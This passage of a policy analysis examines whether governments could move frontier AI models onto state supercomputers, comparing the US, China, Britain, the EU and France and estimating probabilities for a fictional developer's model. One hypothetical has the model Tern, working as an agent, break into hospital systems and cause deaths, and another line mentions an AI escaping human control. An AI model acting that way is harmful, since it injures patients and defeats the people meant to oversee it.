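The plan depends on training becoming too expensive for nearly all private companies. Belfield thought that by 2030 a single training run could need 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4 and five gigawatts of power, almost five times what Amazon's New Carlisle site has now. So far the companies have found the money. If they keep finding it, or if better methods make training cheaper, they will have less reason to join. Belfield expects that building all four institutions could take decades, so the partnership may come too late for the AI it is meant to govern.

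### For and against public ownership

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make an economic case for the state to take over AI companies, one that has little to do with spies or China. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that OpenAI and Anthropic may never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train and become outdated within months, and competitors give away models that are nearly as good.

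If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to save what is useful. Public laboratories would develop the models under the supervision of Congress, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres, as some already run water and electricity services. The laboratories could be open about how they trained their models and would not have to duplicate one another's training runs. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and those who objected could leave.

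Schneier and Sanders's proposal applies only if the market fails, and it hadn't in November, when investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. It could still fail, because a high valuation doesn't make a company profitable. But a state that bought a failed company would need its researchers, and many of them might leave. Schneier and Sanders also assume that Congress would supervise the laboratories well. Their plan resembles a move to national laboratories, but it is meant to make AI public, whereas a security agency would want to keep it secret.

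In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to confiscate AI without waiting for a crash or paying the owners. He describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few very rich men, and cites researchers who help to build it even though they think it could kill everyone. He sees whether the public or the owners should decide what happens with such a technology as a question of sovereignty, and suggests using the Defense Production Act to take it.

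Ackerman's case for confiscation depends on AI being as dangerous as its makers say. He wonders whether some of their warnings are sales talk, and if they are, the comparison with a weapon is much weaker. His case also depends on a government that the public can trust with such a weapon. He worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but confiscation would give it to that same state unless voters changed the state first. The Act also gives the president no clear power to seize a company, let alone without payment.

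Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market research organisation, opposes all of this, including small public shareholdings. He argues that nobody knows in advance which approach to AI will work, so it is better to let many companies try. A government that owned AI companies would also protect them from competitors, he argues. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines so much in their own interest that its chairman, Alfred Kahn, helped abolish it. A government with a stake in AI could also influence what models tell people about politics. Thierer notes that the Trump administration has already used its special share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant open.

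Thierer's argument depends on society being able to survive the mistakes of competing companies. That was true of airlines, where a bad idea cost investors money. If one developer's mistake could cause a pandemic or let an AI escape human control, more experiments would also mean more chances of disaster. He thinks general regulation can deal with the dangers of AI. It may, but only if it is strong enough to stop a reckless company. His fear of political interference is better supported, though private ownership would not prevent it. The government owned no part of Anthropic when officials ordered it to cut off foreign users of Fable 5.

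## How China, Britain and the European Union differ

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, but the American government has no clear legal way to take their models. China also has strong companies, and its government has far more power over them. Britain and the European Union mostly deal with developers that answer to the American government. These differences affect which of the four conditions would prevent a government from moving a model to state supercomputers.

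### How Beijing directs AI companies

On paper, Chinese law gives the state much more power over private companies than American law does. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support state intelligence work, and the Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the security services collect data. A 2010 law lets local governments requisition civilian property once the country mobilises for defence. None of these laws mentions model weights, but a Chinese court probably wouldn't protect a company from the security services on that ground.

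The Communist Party also has cells inside many private firms, and company law requires the firms to accommodate them. Officials can use a cell to learn what managers are planning and to tell them what the Party wants. The existence of a cell doesn't show that the Party has decided anything about a particular model.

The Cairo Review calls this system "state steering". It argues that Beijing has less need to seize a company because it has many milder tools, such as security reviews, model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power. A seizure might also drive away the engineers who made the company valuable. This is one analyst's judgement, but officials' actions since 2025 fit it fairly well.

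China has extended travel limits to AI specialists at private companies. In March 2025, staff at the Hangzhou company DeepSeek began surrendering their passports, soon after its R1 model made it famous. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* said it was unclear whether the company or the authorities had imposed the rule. By May 2026, government agencies required some specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country as well as their seniority. In September, the requirement began to cover the spouses and children of certain executives, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

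The reports of these travel limits rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover. If the reports are right, Beijing has some control over a company's researchers, whom an American order cannot cover. A researcher who cannot leave China can still resign or do mediocre work, but cannot easily join a foreign competitor.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $2 billion for Manus, an AI-agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese regulators reviewed the deal and forced the companies to undo it. They reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China during the investigation. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that export rules proposed in October would require a licence for similar sales, so a company could not escape Chinese control by moving its headquarters.

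State investment in DeepSeek is growing, but it has not obviously brought control. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* revealed who paid for the company's second funding round, in October 2026. According to a summary on the Chinese site ifeng.com, state investors such as China Mobile and China Life supplied 27 per cent of the money raised (not a 27 per cent stake in the company), up from 2 per cent in the first round. In the first round, every investor except the national AI fund had to give up its votes and invest through an entity held by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. The fund put in only a billion yuan each time, less than 1 per cent of the second round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, also described the first round as strengthening Liang's position. The voting terms of the second round do not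 appear to be public.

Beijing could influence AI companies more by controlling their chips than by owning their shares, but there is less evidence that officials do this to particular companies. President Trump has said Beijing mostly refuses to let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's H200 chips because it wants them to develop their own, according to Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Freedom Bunker's *DeepSeek Is Now Designing Huawei’s AI Chips* (2026), a repost of a commentary on another report by The Information, says Huawei plans to give DeepSeek most of its supply of a new training chip in 2027. Officials may have arranged this, but Huawei's engineers have also reportedly worked at DeepSeek's offices and used its suggestions in their designs, which would give Huawei a commercial reason to favour it. If Beijing did decide who got the scarcest chips, it could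 choose which company trained the country's next leading model without moving anything to a state supercomputer.

### What open weights change

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, and Alibaba and Zhipu publish many of theirs. Any agency with enough chips can download one of these models, install it on an isolated network and retrain it on secret data. The developer doesn't have to do any of the work that OpenAI did at Los Alamos, and may never learn that the agency has a copy. The third condition, that the company agrees or the government can compel it, therefore no longer matters for that model.

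Chinese military purchasing records show plenty of interest in private companies' AI models. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters found a dozen tenders in 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

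In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published more of these records, which Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises. A notice from October 2024 called for Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network, where staff could adapt them. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range, to support "intelligent attack".

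A tender shows what a unit wanted to buy, but not what it received or how well the product worked. The committees did not identify any live operation that used DeepSeek. Some powerful Chinese military institutions back the model while others remain sceptical, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*.

The tenders cannot prove that DeepSeek itself helps the military, because a contractor could install its models without contacting the company. A US State Department spokesperson did say that DeepSeek had "willingly" supported China's military and intelligence operations, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. The committees have somewhat better evidence about Zhipu. People associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit visited its headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026, and the committees had "moderate confidence" that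 this indicated a channel between the unit and the company. They did not say what the visitors discussed. Some months earlier, the Cairo Review had found no evidence that Chinese AI companies were deeply involved with the military. A model that a company had trained for the army and never published would be much stronger evidence of cooperation than either the tenders or the visits.

Foreign governments can download the same files, and Beijing now wants more control over what they get. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. ChinaTalk reads the proposal as requiring a company to get a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten best on any of several measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*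 describes a narrower rule, covering models trained on "important data" that also meet such a criterion. The law firm Akin, in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), wrote on 20 November that the scope was still unsettled, although exporters already had a temporary duty to register exports.

The draft does not look like an attempt to end open releases. *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the state-media outlet Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as promising automatic licences for open-source work and an exemption for technology already published. A social-media account linked to the state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). But through registration the government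 can learn of a release in advance, and it might later refuse to allow it.

A foreign ministry that relies on Chinese open weights could then keep using its current model but might not get the next one. Los Alamos depends on OpenAI for new models in much the same way.

### What the state machines can run

The earlier Venado example used a hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters. Openly available models of at least that size now exist, such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, so a government that wants a large model for its own supercomputer could install one.

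China's national supercomputing centres can certainly host models. In February 2025 a state platform that links the centres began offering versions of DeepSeek's R1. The centres are less clearly suited to training. In 2022 Chinese researchers trained an experimental model on a Sunway supercomputer, built with Chinese processors, at just over 10¹⁸ operations a second, roughly Venado's useful speed. LineShine, which leads the Top500, may train models faster, but its rank doesn't measure training speed.

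Britain's Isambard-AI, which cost about £225 million, opened in Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 of the same Nvidia Grace Hopper chips as Venado. JUPITER, which the EU and Germany paid for, opened at Jülich that September with about 24,000 of these chips. The European Commission also wants up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, and has proposed a €20 billion fund to help build them.

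The table uses the same assumptions as for the American machines. The smaller training run is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about what the largest released Chinese models took, according to Epoch AI estimates that ChinaTalk cites. The larger is 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the figure assumed earlier for a frontier model.

| Machine | Copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model | Time for 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
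|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | 170 | 3.5 months | 7 years |
| JUPITER | 750 | 24 days | 20 months |
| One gigafactory, with Blackwell chips (planned) | Over 6,000 | 2 days | 58 days |

JUPITER could therefore do the final training run for a model on the scale of China's largest in under a month, if scientists gave up the whole machine. Europe has no such model even though this computer could train one. Chinese companies also have tested methods, experienced staff and their own chips for the many experiments that come before that run. DeepSeek reportedly aims to deploy more than 160,000 Huawei chips, so even if officials in Beijing wanted to direct its next model, they would probably leave the work on the company's machines.

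Isambard is mainly a shared machine for research such as medical imaging and drug design. The government plans to expand Britain's public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty Isambards in one place could complete the larger run in just over four months, but the government intends to spread the new capacity over several sites, and the companies' largest runs will probably be much bigger by 2030.

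### Why Britain bargains

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the science department, is the world's best-known government body for testing frontier models. It has no statutory power to make companies provide a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic let it and its American counterpart test OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024.

Britain's access to companies' models has become quite deep. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given British and American testers several versions of its systems, from unprotected models to ones with every safeguard. The testers found weaknesses in the safeguards, and Anthropic fixed them. OpenAI described similar work on its products that month. The companies get free help from specialists, some of whom have access to secret information about threats, and can tell customers that outsiders have examined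 the model. Britain learns what a model can do before its enemies or its public can use it. The British government has also signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of which obliges a company to hand over model weights.

In an emergency, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets British ministers make regulations to requisition or confiscate property "with or without compensation". Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, but the power as worded is broader than any that an American president clearly has.

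Britain would struggle to find a model worth taking, because American companies train theirs elsewhere. A data centre in Britain might hold a copy to serve local customers, but the weights would probably be encrypted. If Britain took the copy, the developer would presumably never send it another model, and Washington might retaliate. Britain would also lose the early access it now gets for free, while the copy it had taken became outdated.

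Google DeepMind is hard to classify because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but Alphabet, Google's American parent, owns it and controls the machines that run its models. British ministers could hinder DeepMind's work in London, but they could not get a working copy of its next model without Alphabet's help.

The institute's testers can't protect Britain's bargained access from American restrictions. The June order about Fable 5 applied, as worded, to Britons too, and Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that it also covered Mythos 5. Britain therefore has a good reason to want its own copy of a leading model, and Isambard could run one. Britain would still need the developer's agreement and, for a model under American export controls, the US government's permission.

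### Inspection and possession in the European Union

Unlike Britain, the EU has made some of its demands law. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then test the model for dangers, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, including against companies based outside the EU that offer their models there.

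The Commission's powers over a provider build on one another:

1. It can demand documents and information, including the results of the provider's own tests.
2. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. The provider must give access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".
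3. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. It can fine a provider that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This power lets the Commission inspect a model but not take possession of it. An inspector may put thousands of questions to the model and read the code around it. If the questions were hard to settle without access to the weights, the Commission might argue that "technical means" include examining them, but the company could offer to let experts do so on its own machines. Either way, the inspectors would leave with findings but without a copy of the model that a ministry could retrain, use for its daily work, or keep running if the company withdrew.

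The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the armed forces could not use it to obtain a model. A provider that dislikes the Commission's demands can stop offering the model in Europe. It would lose customers, but withdrawing would also end the Commission's authority over the model.

France comes closer than the Commission to having both a developer and a reason to host its models. Mistral, a Paris company, is Europe's best-known developer of large models. When it released its first, Mistral 7B, in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, an EU-funded supercomputer in Italy, along with CoreWeave, a commercial cloud company. This is a small precedent for training on state machines, but the arrangement gave no government control over Mistral, which owned the model and published its weights. Mistral relied more on commercial computing as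 it grew. In 2025 it announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips, more than three times as many as Isambard.

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control. The ministry had ordered a classified AI supercomputer in 2024. The arrangement resembles the one at Los Alamos, except that the customer is an army and the supplier is a national company that needs the business. The French government could also use the law to compel a company. Since 2023 it has been able to requisition goods, services and people in response to grave threats, whereas the Defense Production Act does not allow the conscription of engineers. France has not needed to try this with Mistral, which is willing to cooperate. However, Mistral's models have generally trailed the best American ones, and requisitioning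 the company would not change that.

### The weakest condition in each case

The table covers moving a developer's best model to a state supercomputer. France has a separate entry because EU members remain responsible for their own national security.

| Government | Needs more than access | Has adequate machines | Can get consent or compel | Prefers a move | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
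| China | Yes, for military and secret work | To host; companies' machines suit training better | Very probably | Seldom, because it can direct the company in place | Preferring a move |
| Britain | Yes, because Washington can cut access | To host | Not without the developer and Washington | Probably, if one were on offer | Consent or compulsion |
| European Commission | No, since its task is inspection | To host; training awaits the gigafactories | It can compel inspection, not delivery | No | Needing more than access |
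| France | Yes, for defence | To host, not to train a frontier model | Yes, with Mistral | For secret work | Adequate machines for training |

The judgement about China would change if a leading company stopped publishing its weights and resisted the state. According to the Cairo Review, Beijing might then consider harsher measures, as it might during a war over Taiwan or after an American breakthrough, but it would probably still start with tighter licensing, compulsory access and control over computing power. Officials could also take the weights, but a company that complied with those measures would already be doing most of what they wanted.

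A government has fewer options when another state's law governs the developer. It can ask for access, as Britain does, or set conditions for selling in its market, as the EU does. It can also download an open-weight model, which gives it a lasting copy but no influence over the next version.

Refusing foreign developers access to domestic models does not fully work either. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. The researchers did not need the models' weights, and they did this even though neither company offers its services in China.

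A government can also ban its own agencies from using a foreign model. According to Freedom Bunker, an order that the US Homeland Security Department published on 19 October requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and outside services built on its models. Ordinary companies may still use them. The House committees found that Chinese open models were already common in the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Their recommendations include finding out where the models are running and building an American alternative, since firms chose the Chinese ones largely for their price and because they could adapt them freely.

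## Two cases assessed step by step

In the United States, which of the four conditions is weakest depends on what officials want to move. Two hypothetical cases about Halden, a fictional company that developed a model called Tern, show why. In the first, a nuclear weapons laboratory wants a copy of Tern for secret work. In the second, Tern causes a disaster, and officials want Halden to train and run its next model only on state machines.

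In each case, the probability of each condition assumes that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying the four probabilities gives the chance of a move. These probabilities are illustrative. The evidence makes some values more reasonable than others, but it can't show whether a probability should be 0.5 or 0.6.

### A copy for a weapons laboratory

The laboratory wants Tern to read old test records and set up simulations of ageing warheads. Halden already sells access to Tern. Will a copy be running on a government supercomputer within 18 months?

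| Condition | Probability, given those above | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access is not enough | 0.9 | Weapons data may not go to Halden's ordinary servers |
| Adequate machines in time | 0.9 | Venado can hold dozens of copies of a large model |
| Halden agrees, or the government compels it | 0.8 | OpenAI agreed, but no similar case is public |
| The laboratory prefers a move | 0.6 | Its simulations are on its own machines, but secret clouds are an alternative |

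The result is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 39 per cent.

The agency's interest is well documented. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks, the head of the NNSA writes that the weapons laboratories are linking their supercomputers and using secret data with AI to improve warhead designs and speed up production. He is promoting his own programme, so the article is better evidence of what the agency wants than of what AI has achieved at the laboratories.

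The machines would probably be available too. If Venado were too busy, Los Alamos could wait for Mission, which ExecutiveGov's *LANL Transitions Most Production Computing to OpenCHAMI* says should be fully running in 2027.

Halden's consent is less certain, because OpenAI itself chose a cloud arrangement for the Pentagon. Legal compulsion adds almost nothing to this figure, since a laboratory that was refused would probably ask another company. If the laboratory would accept any leading model, the chance that some company agreed might be 0.95, which would raise the result to 46 per cent.

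The laboratory's preference matters most. It used to have a strong reason to run the model itself, because no cloud was approved for nuclear weapons data, but in June NNSA (2026) announced that it had set up an approved one with Amazon. According to Constantin (2026), intelligence agencies will have another option because CoreWeave, a cloud company, and Leidos, a defence contractor, plan to run AI computing inside data centres that meet the government's rules for secret intelligence.

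A cloud that can store weapons data may not be able to run a large model alongside the laboratory's simulations, so the supercomputer is still the more likely choice, at 0.6. If the cloud proved unsuitable and that figure rose to 0.9, the chance of a move would be 58 per cent. If the cloud worked well, the figure might fall to 0.3 and the chance of a move to 19 per cent. The laboratory could still use Tern in that case, but not on its own supercomputer.

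### The next model after a disaster

Now suppose that Tern, working as an agent for a customer, breaks into hospital computers in several states and shuts them down for days, and patients die. Some officials demand that Halden train Tern 2 only on government computers and that nobody run it anywhere else.

| Condition | Probability, given those above | Chance of a move if this figure alone were 0.8 |
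|---|---|---|
| The officials' interest requires exclusive control | 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Adequate machines within a year | 0.3 | 7.2% |
| Halden agrees, or the government compels it | 0.5 | 4.3% |
| Officials prefer a move to the alternatives | 0.3 | 7.2% |

The result is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 3 per cent.

*Exclusive control.* The Cairo Review lists four triggers that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model with a widely recognised dangerous ability, a major development that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. The hospital disaster would be the first of these and perhaps the second. But after the incidents of 2026, officials mostly wanted information and early access, and members of Congress proposed shutdown powers. Even after deaths, a reliable off switch and resident inspectors might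 satisfy them. The 0.6 estimate is based on the assumption that these measures probably would not be enough.

The El Capitan supercomputer would need about 11 months for one large training run, leaving no capacity for the experiments that come before it. Solstice would be fast enough but has no opening date.

There seems to be an even chance that Halden would agree to the move or be forced to make it. Halden would face lawsuits and public anger, so it might welcome the government's protection, and a frightened Congress could pass a new law requiring it to move. But nobody has tested the existing laws for this purpose, and Halden's researchers could resign.

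*Preference.* Officials who had Halden's consent, or the power to compel it, could get results faster by sending orders to the company's own data centre.

The figures for machines and preference both start at 0.3, so raising either by the same amount has the same effect on the result. The machines figure matters most in practice, because a single decision could raise it a lot. Pilz and colleagues point out that public bodies can often use private AI supercomputers through cloud services. If the government leased a large private data centre, put its own guards on it and called it a state machine, a figure of 0.8 would be reasonable, and the chance of a move would rise to about 7 per cent. But the government might well lease the building where Halden already trains its models, in which case Tern 2 would stay where it was and the main change would be who gave the orders.

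Even if the state's supercomputers were perfect, the chance of a move would rise only to 9 per cent, because the government would still find it easier to send orders to Halden than to move its work.

A forecasting workshop provides a rough outside check. Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to imagine that, by the end of 2035, someone in the United States had built an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. On average, they gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would have built and acquired the first such system. They gave only 4 per cent each to a project carried out entirely in one government laboratory and to one that began in a private company and moved to a government laboratory partway through. They thought a consortium of several laboratories (14 per cent)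 or a single private contractor (9 per cent) was more likely.

Four participants doubted that a government laboratory could catch up in time, because these laboratories were far behind in computing and especially in talent. The workshop's forecasts are not directly comparable with the Tern 2 estimate, since the workshop assumed no disaster and allowed until 2035. Participants were also very unsure, giving an average range of 11 to 61 per cent around the forecast of 34 per cent. The forecasts therefore suggest that a low figure for Tern 2 is reasonable, but they do not show that 3 per cent is more accurate than 7 per cent.

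### Errors that spoil these estimates

Counting a hosted copy as a transfer of control would mean misreading the laboratory's 39 per cent as the chance that the state takes over Halden. That is more than ten times the figure for Tern 2. The workshop avoided this mistake by defining a government-led project as one in which officials both decide whether training starts or stops and acquire the finished model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that a law requiring companies to give the government copies of certain models would not, by itself, meet this definition. The mistake is easy to spot because the evidence covers only where the weights are, not who could stop the company's next training run.

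A government may also threaten a company without having the power to make it comply. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the administration would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", and that it had many other tools. Export controls could cut off Halden's foreign customers and foreign staff, but they could not force Halden to train Tern 2 at a national laboratory. Similarly, the Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic did not show that the law would work.

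Threats have some value as evidence, because a frightened company may consent. But someone who gives them too much weight will support a high estimate of the chance of compulsion by quoting an official, and will be unable to name a statute, court ruling or completed transfer.

The Top500 ranking is the wrong measure of computing here and can make an estimate too low or too high. It misleadingly makes Lux, whose score TechRadar puts at about a sixth of Frontier's, look too weak to host a large model, and makes second-placed El Capitan look ready to train Tern 2.

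Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission and the rest is for sale, so a training run that would take four years on the whole machine would take eight on the Genesis half. An estimate probably contains this error if it cites a Top500 rank, gives exaflops without the precision, or counts a machine's full speed without subtracting other users' time.

Different agencies may each meet one of the four conditions while no agency meets them all. In the Tern 2 case, an intelligence agency might want exclusive control, while the Energy Department owned El Capitan and needed it for nuclear simulations. The Commerce Department would administer export controls, and Congress would control funding. If they disagreed, the move could fail even though the government as a whole seemed to have everything it needed.

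The events of 2026 give some reason to expect this. According to the Cairo Review, White House officials, intelligence agencies, AI companies and cloud providers improvised the decision about Fable 5 together. The Cato Institute complains that nobody knows which agency is supposed to judge whether AI companies keep their commitments. The workshop's participants were almost evenly split on who would control a government-led project, giving the military and intelligence agencies 46 per cent and civilian agencies 54.

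One can check for this error by replacing "the government" in each condition with the name of an agency. The weapons laboratory case passes fairly easily, since the NNSA both wants the model and oversees the machine. The plan for Tern 2 needs at least three agencies and probably Congress.

The last error is to treat the conditions as independent when a crisis would raise several of them together. Suppose the hospital disaster is equally likely to be one that the country soon gets over or one that terrifies Congress:

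| Condition | Soon over | Terrifying | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive control | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Adequate machines | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Consent or compulsion | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Preference for a move | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| All four | 0.1% | 14.4% | 7.3% |

The true chance in this example is 7 per cent. Multiplying the averages for the four conditions, which are the same as before, gives only 3 per cent. That is too low because almost all of the true chance comes from the terrifying disaster, in which every condition is more likely.

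Conditional probabilities account for this. If officials turn out to want exclusive control, the disaster was probably the terrifying kind, so the later probabilities should rise, here to 0.35 for machines, 0.71 for consent or compulsion and 0.48 for preference. Multiplying these by 0.6 gives 7 per cent. The original 3 per cent is therefore right only if 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 already allow for what meeting the earlier conditions would imply about the crisis.

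People often forget to make this allowance. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six things that Donald Trump had to do to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50 per cent, which implied an overall chance of less than 2 per cent. After Trump passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. A candidate who had survived four stages was clearly stronger than Silver had assumed. A forecaster makes the same mistake with Tern 2 if they estimate the chance of compulsion by picturing Congress in an ordinary week.

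Yudkowsky also warns that a forecaster who avoids very high probabilities can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages. For example, the forecaster could split Halden's consent to the laboratory copy into approval by its board, investors and engineers, and give each a cautious 0.8. The chance of a move would then fall from 39 to 25 per cent without any new information about Halden.
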